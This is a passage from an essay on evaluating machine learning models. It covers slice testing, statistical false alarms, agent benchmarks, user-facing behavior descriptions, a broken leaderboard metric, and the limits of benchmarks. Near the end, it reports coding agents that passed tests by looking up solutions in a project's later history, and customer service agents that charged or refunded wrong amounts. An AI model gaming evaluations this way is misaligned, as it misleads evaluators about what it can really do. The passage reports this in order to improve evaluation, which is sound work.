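and the team should expect two. With a hundred such checks it should expect five. A rule that a model must fail fewer than five tests, like the one the chatbot engineer complained about, would then block a perfectly acceptable model more often than not. Real slices overlap, so their tests tend to fail together and the exact figures will differ, but the problem remains.

One remedy is to report a confidence interval, a range of true accuracies compatible with the result. If a model gets 16 of 25 recordings right, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 80%, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model meets the 65% standard. If it gets 256 of 400 right, the score is still 64%, but the interval narrows to about 59% to 69%. Emma could decide to raise an alarm only when the whole interval is below 65%. With 25 recordings, the model would then have to get 11 or fewer right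 to trigger the alarm, and she would miss a model with a true accuracy of 50% about two times in three.

Someone who looks through dozens of histograms and saves the worst slice has probably picked one that scored badly partly by chance, and retesting it on the same recordings will repeat the error. New recordings give a fair result, but they can be expensive. If 2% of recordings are quiet, Emma needs about 20,000 new ones to get 400 quiet ones. She could ask people to speak softly instead, which is cheaper, but those recordings may not sound like her customers.

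The team can also correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of checks. If the overall limit is 5%, each of forty checks gets 0.125%. This works even if the slices overlap, but the team misses more real failures. On a slice of 100 recordings, a score of 56% is low enough to conclude at the usual 5% level that the true accuracy is under 65%. After the correction, the score has to be 49% or lower.

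Zeno helps by displaying each slice's size next to its score, but the unit test doesn't take size into account. CheckList can generate hundreds of examples, so a shortage of data like Emma's is rare. But two hundred sentences from one template vary much less than two hundred from different people, and a long list of tests produces false alarms however the developer obtained the inputs.

The best remedy depends on what happens after an alarm. A team can accept a few false alarms in order to catch more failures if each alarm only prompts someone to listen to twenty recordings, but it should want a larger slice and stronger evidence if an alarm stops a release.

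### Testing language models and agents

*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that researchers have adapted CheckList to machine translation, hate speech detection, clinical text and twelve languages, but that CheckList's templates are complex to design. Newer language models are harder to test because a question can have many acceptable answers, and the same model may answer differently each time.

Metamorphic testing helps when correct answers are scarce. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that combine it with large language models, most published since ChatGPT appeared. *LLMORPH* (2026) automates the process. The user supplies unlabeled texts and picks a task and the relations that should hold, so labeling costs no longer limit how much data the user can test.

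Agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, need a different comparison because two runs may take different steps and word their replies differently, yet both book the right flight. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore checks the final state, such as whether the booking exists under the right passenger's name. Gupta reworded 20 tasks, added irrelevant details and had the simulated user correct themselves partway through. The success rate of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, a difference of 14 runs out of 160, all on the same few tasks. The model is also well behind those of late 2026, so the method is more useful now than the numbers.

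Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that besides checking outcomes, researchers should work out an agent's decision strategy by changing its surroundings and watching what it does. An agent that ignores the user's budget for most of the search and still books the right flight would pass Gupta's check, but it might book the wrong flight next time.

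Small slices make results noisy, and so does variation between runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, if its runs are independent. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore uses repeated trials instead of a single pass-or-fail verdict to decide whether an agent has become worse after an update. Because repetition is expensive, it adjusts the number of trials to how much the agent's behavior varies, and it reports cutting costs by a factor of 5 to 20 with its full set of techniques. More runs don't make up for too few cases, since running a model 16 times on each of 25 recordings gives 400 results but still tests it on only 25 recordings.

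These tests also need a way to judge the outputs. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends combining language models as graders with fixed rules, human reviewers and repeated runs, because model graders have biases such as a preference for longer answers. Automatic grading can also report many false failures. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) turned developers' published safety claims into tests and altered prompts that two models normally refuse. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to comply after the change, but when people checked them, only 19 were real failures.

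## What slice results add for users and leaderboard readers

Developers who run such tests learn where a model fails, but the people who use it usually see one overall figure at most. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) proposed giving users *behavior descriptions*, short statements of how a model performs on a particular slice, for instance that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. Users can then accept the model's answer where it is usually right and overrule it where it is usually wrong. The researchers see this as a stopgap while developers improve the model, since fixing one failure often takes expensive new data and can cause other failures.

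### An experiment with reviews, satellite images and birds

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 25 to each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, sort satellite images into ten types, or identify ten species of bird. Some worked unaided. Others saw suggestions from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The rest saw the same information, plus a behavior description whenever an item came from one of two weak slices.

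The researchers scripted the AI's suggestions instead of using a real model, so that everyone who had the AI saw the same number of errors in 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one weak slice and 1 of 5 in the other. Its overall accuracy was 22 of 30, or 73.3%, well below the advertised 90%. Reaching 90% with two such weak slices would have required a much longer task.

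| Task | Slice with 2 of 5 right | Slice with 1 of 5 right |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The researchers excluded 13 people who failed an attention check and three who scored below 10%. Among the other 209, participants with descriptions did better than unaided ones on reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 percentage points) and birds (0 to 16 points). The two groups did not differ significantly on satellite images. Unaided participants already got about 90% of those right, so a much less accurate AI could do little to improve their accuracy.

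These comparisons combine the effect of the AI with the effect of the descriptions. Comparing people who had the AI and descriptions with people who had only the AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, and Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference in overall accuracy between those groups on any task. But the intervals above are 16 points wide, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a five-point benefit.

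Descriptions helped most clearly on the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse than people with no AI, who could tell the two species apart and had no bad advice to follow. Descriptions largely solved this problem, and people who had them did significantly better than those with suggestions alone. None of the other five weak slices showed a significant difference between conditions.

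The result for reviews is more puzzling, because participants with descriptions averaged less than the 73.3% they would have scored by accepting every AI suggestion. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's suggestions on ordinary reviews and reversed them on both weak slices would have scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 86.7%. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions didn't make it clear enough whether to overrule the AI. Telling participants to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

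Cabrera and colleagues also argue that descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, perhaps because its errors seemed more predictable. But the significant differences they report on those items are between people with the AI and people without it, so the evidence that descriptions had any effect there is weak. In an exploratory analysis, participants with descriptions improved from the first item to the last, by roughly 18 points on reviews and 9 points on birds, so they may have needed practice to use the information.

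Descriptions did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. This may reassure companies that fear admitting to weak slices will put customers off, although each group had only 25 people.

Everyone who had the AI also saw the 90% accuracy figure, which was inflated, so the experiment tested adding slice results to a headline figure and can't show what happens when they replace one. The weak slices also made up a third of the items. If an AI gets 95% of ordinary cases right and 30% of weak ones, its overall accuracy is 90% only when about 8% of cases are weak. Correcting its errors on those cases would then raise overall accuracy by only about a quarter as much as in the experiment. The participants were also not experts, and their mistakes, such as confusing a glacier with a cloud, harmed no one.

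### How a broken metric came to light

People who choose a model from a public leaderboard may never see any of its outputs. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the company's ranking of open language models, describes how Cabrera's Zeno team looked at the outputs behind a score. The leaderboard had recently added DROP, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and works out an answer through steps such as counting or sorting things in it. The great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on other benchmarks.

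Part of the problem was how the scoring program handled numbers. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model writes "10", two line breaks, and then a new text that starts with the word "Passage". The program splits text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so "10" stays attached to "Passage". The program then rewrites numbers as decimals. The right answer becomes "10.0", but the model's "10" is left unchanged because it isn't recognized as a number while attached to a word. When the program later separates the two and compares the model's words with the right answer, "10" doesn't match "10.0", so the model gets no credit for a correct answer.

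The Zeno team then found two more patterns in the outputs of five models. No model got any answer with a decimal point right, and good models that wrote long outputs had lower F1 scores. The likely cause of both patterns was that the software stopped a model's output at the first period. This cut "12.25" down to "12". A model that gave a whole number and moved to a new line kept generating text until it reached a period, often inventing the next passage in the style of its examples. The extra words lowered its F1 score. If six other words follow a correct one-word answer, precision is 1/7 and recall is 1, so the F1 score is 25%.

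Hugging Face tried cutting the saved outputs at the first line break and recalculating the scores, which then agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But this couldn't recover the missing half of "12.25". Correct scores would have required rerunning more than half the examples, and the leaderboard's last full update had taken eight years of GPU time. The software also followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so somebody would have to write a new version first. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until a new version was written.

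Here the scores for individual answers were wrong, so every average of them was wrong too, including the averages for slices. This differs from a valid average that hides a weak slice. A table with 0% next to "decimal answers" could have convinced readers that no model could handle decimals. Someone had to read the outputs to see that the software had cut them off. The aggregate metric also helped, because the strangely low overall scores made Hugging Face investigate.

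### Publishing more than a table

In the October 2023 slides, Cabrera gave the Open LLM Leaderboard and three other sites as examples of evaluations that end in a table of aggregate metrics. Cabrera instead proposed interactive reports that combine text, charts and individual examples. The charts draw directly on the evaluation data, so a reader can check a claim against the outputs, and the author can rerun the report on a new model. According to the summary of the talk by Cabrera and Becker, both developers and outside auditors could use Zeno to share evaluations this way.

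*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, December 2023) put the idea into practice. It compared Google's Gemini Pro with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and two other models on ten datasets, and linked each group of results to a Zeno report. Cabrera and Alex Bäuerle helped with the visualizations and the fine-grained analysis. The models are long obsolete, but the translation results are still a good example of a misleading average. The scores below measure how closely a model's translations from English match reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

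| Languages | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| The 8 in which Gemini Pro blocked no more than half its responses | 53.3 | 52.4 |

Gemini Pro translated slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the languages where it usually answered. In the other twelve, it blocked most of its responses and scored close to zero, so its overall average makes it look like a terrible translator. Gemini Pro was the better choice for a company translating into Romanian, and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one translating into Tamil.

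Some of the study's other slices are less convincing. It splits reasoning into 27 tasks, most with 250 questions, and highlights the tasks with the largest gaps between models. A score of 70% on 250 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so some of those gaps are probably due largely to chance. Akter and colleagues found no strong pattern in which reasoning tasks suited which model.

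Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues made much the same case as Cabrera in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* in April 2023. They want researchers to break down results by any feature likely to affect performance and to release the result for every test item. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They also describe an AI that was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital that knew only the overall result might replace its radiologists, but knowing about the missed cancers would give it a reason to keep them alongside the AI.

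Cabrera's tools are mainly for people who know how a model will be used, whereas Burnell and colleagues put more emphasis on letting outsiders check a developer's claims. They argue that results are worth releasing even without labels for possible slices, because other researchers can add the labels. They admit that labeling takes a lot of work and that small slices can produce false findings, and they recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible.

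*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) renews the demand and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 test items. It focuses mainly on whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. For instance, if weak models answer a question correctly as often as strong ones, the question may be faulty or may test something other than the intended skill. Overall scores can't reveal this, and slices based on users' characteristics may not either. Reporting guidelines have also begun to cover slices. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain how their aggregate and subgroup results relate, including how they weighted the groups.

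### Complaints that slices don't answer

Even a complete breakdown covers only what is in the benchmark. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "language understanding". One of their examples is GLUE, a set of English language tasks. Its creators asked colleagues for ideas and narrowed down the 30 proposals partly on practical grounds such as licensing. Another example is ImageNet, a collection of labeled photos. In its 2011 version, 45% of the photos came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. A breakdown by country would show the shortage of Indian photos but give little evidence of how a model performs in India.

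Raji and colleagues share Cabrera's worry that overall scores can hide poor performance on minority groups, and the alternatives they recommend include breakdowns by group and test suites such as CheckList. But they object mainly to the claims people make from benchmarks. Even if a model did equally well on every slice of GLUE, its developer would have no grounds for saying it understands language in general. This objection applies less to Cabrera's approach when evaluators start from a particular product and ask what could go wrong there.

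Competition on leaderboards causes other problems. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true level. Treating that score as accurate is the same mistake as saving the worst of dozens of slices and trusting its score, except that here the company benefits.

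Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which helps a company train models to win there. Several of the researchers had submitted models to the site for the AI company Cohere, an interest they acknowledge. The researchers agree with Cabrera that relying on one leaderboard is risky, but slices wouldn't fix the problems they found. A company could just as easily publish only its best slice results. Their proposals include a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions.

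A pass-or-fail result for an agent leaves out how the agent reached it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases of misleading results. Some coding agents passed by finding the solution in the project's later history, while others failed because a tool was missing. Customer service agents refunded or charged people more than double the correct amount. On an airline booking benchmark, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate agents' reliability by nearly 50%.

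Like Cabrera, Kirgis and colleagues think overall success rates hide failures that matter in use. Their complaint would still apply if there were only one task and nothing to average. They argue that designing better benchmarks wouldn't fully solve the problem, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might take. Evaluators could also use logs to create new slices, for example by labeling every run in which the agent looked up the answer and calculating the success rate without those runs. Reading logs is imperfect too, and a success rate based on mislabeled runs would be no better than the original.

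### Why shared scores have lasted

A single score on a common test is easy to produce and compare. Burnell and colleagues accept this, and Raji and colleagues describe how useful such tests were to speech recognition and machine translation from the 1980s on. Researchers who had got new results twice a year could test an idea every hour. Facial recognition researchers had no good way to compare their algorithms until the US government created a shared collection of photos in the 1990s.

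Moritz Hardt offers a more scientific defense of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and distort what models can do, but argues that they have been good at ranking models. Models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on other image datasets too, although accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. Researchers also trained the leading model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection they had built from noisy web data, and got the same ranking.

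This is a good reason to keep shared scores for comparing model designs. The scores are less helpful for deciding whether a model is good enough for a particular group of users. Model B in the invented example at the start could score higher than Model A on many datasets and still get every input in the small slice wrong.

Hardt also thinks rankings have become less reliable for language models. Benchmark creators now often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the leading ones. Language models also differ in how much material resembling the test they saw in training, so a worse model can rank higher because it saw more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that existing benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are meant to test similar skills. They propose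 giving every model the same training on a task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a related method, which needs no separate training data, also made the rankings on two math benchmarks agree much more closely.

Equal practice allows a fairer comparison between models that developers intend to train further. The adjusted ranking is less useful to a company that plans to use a model as released, because its customers will get the model without the extra practice.
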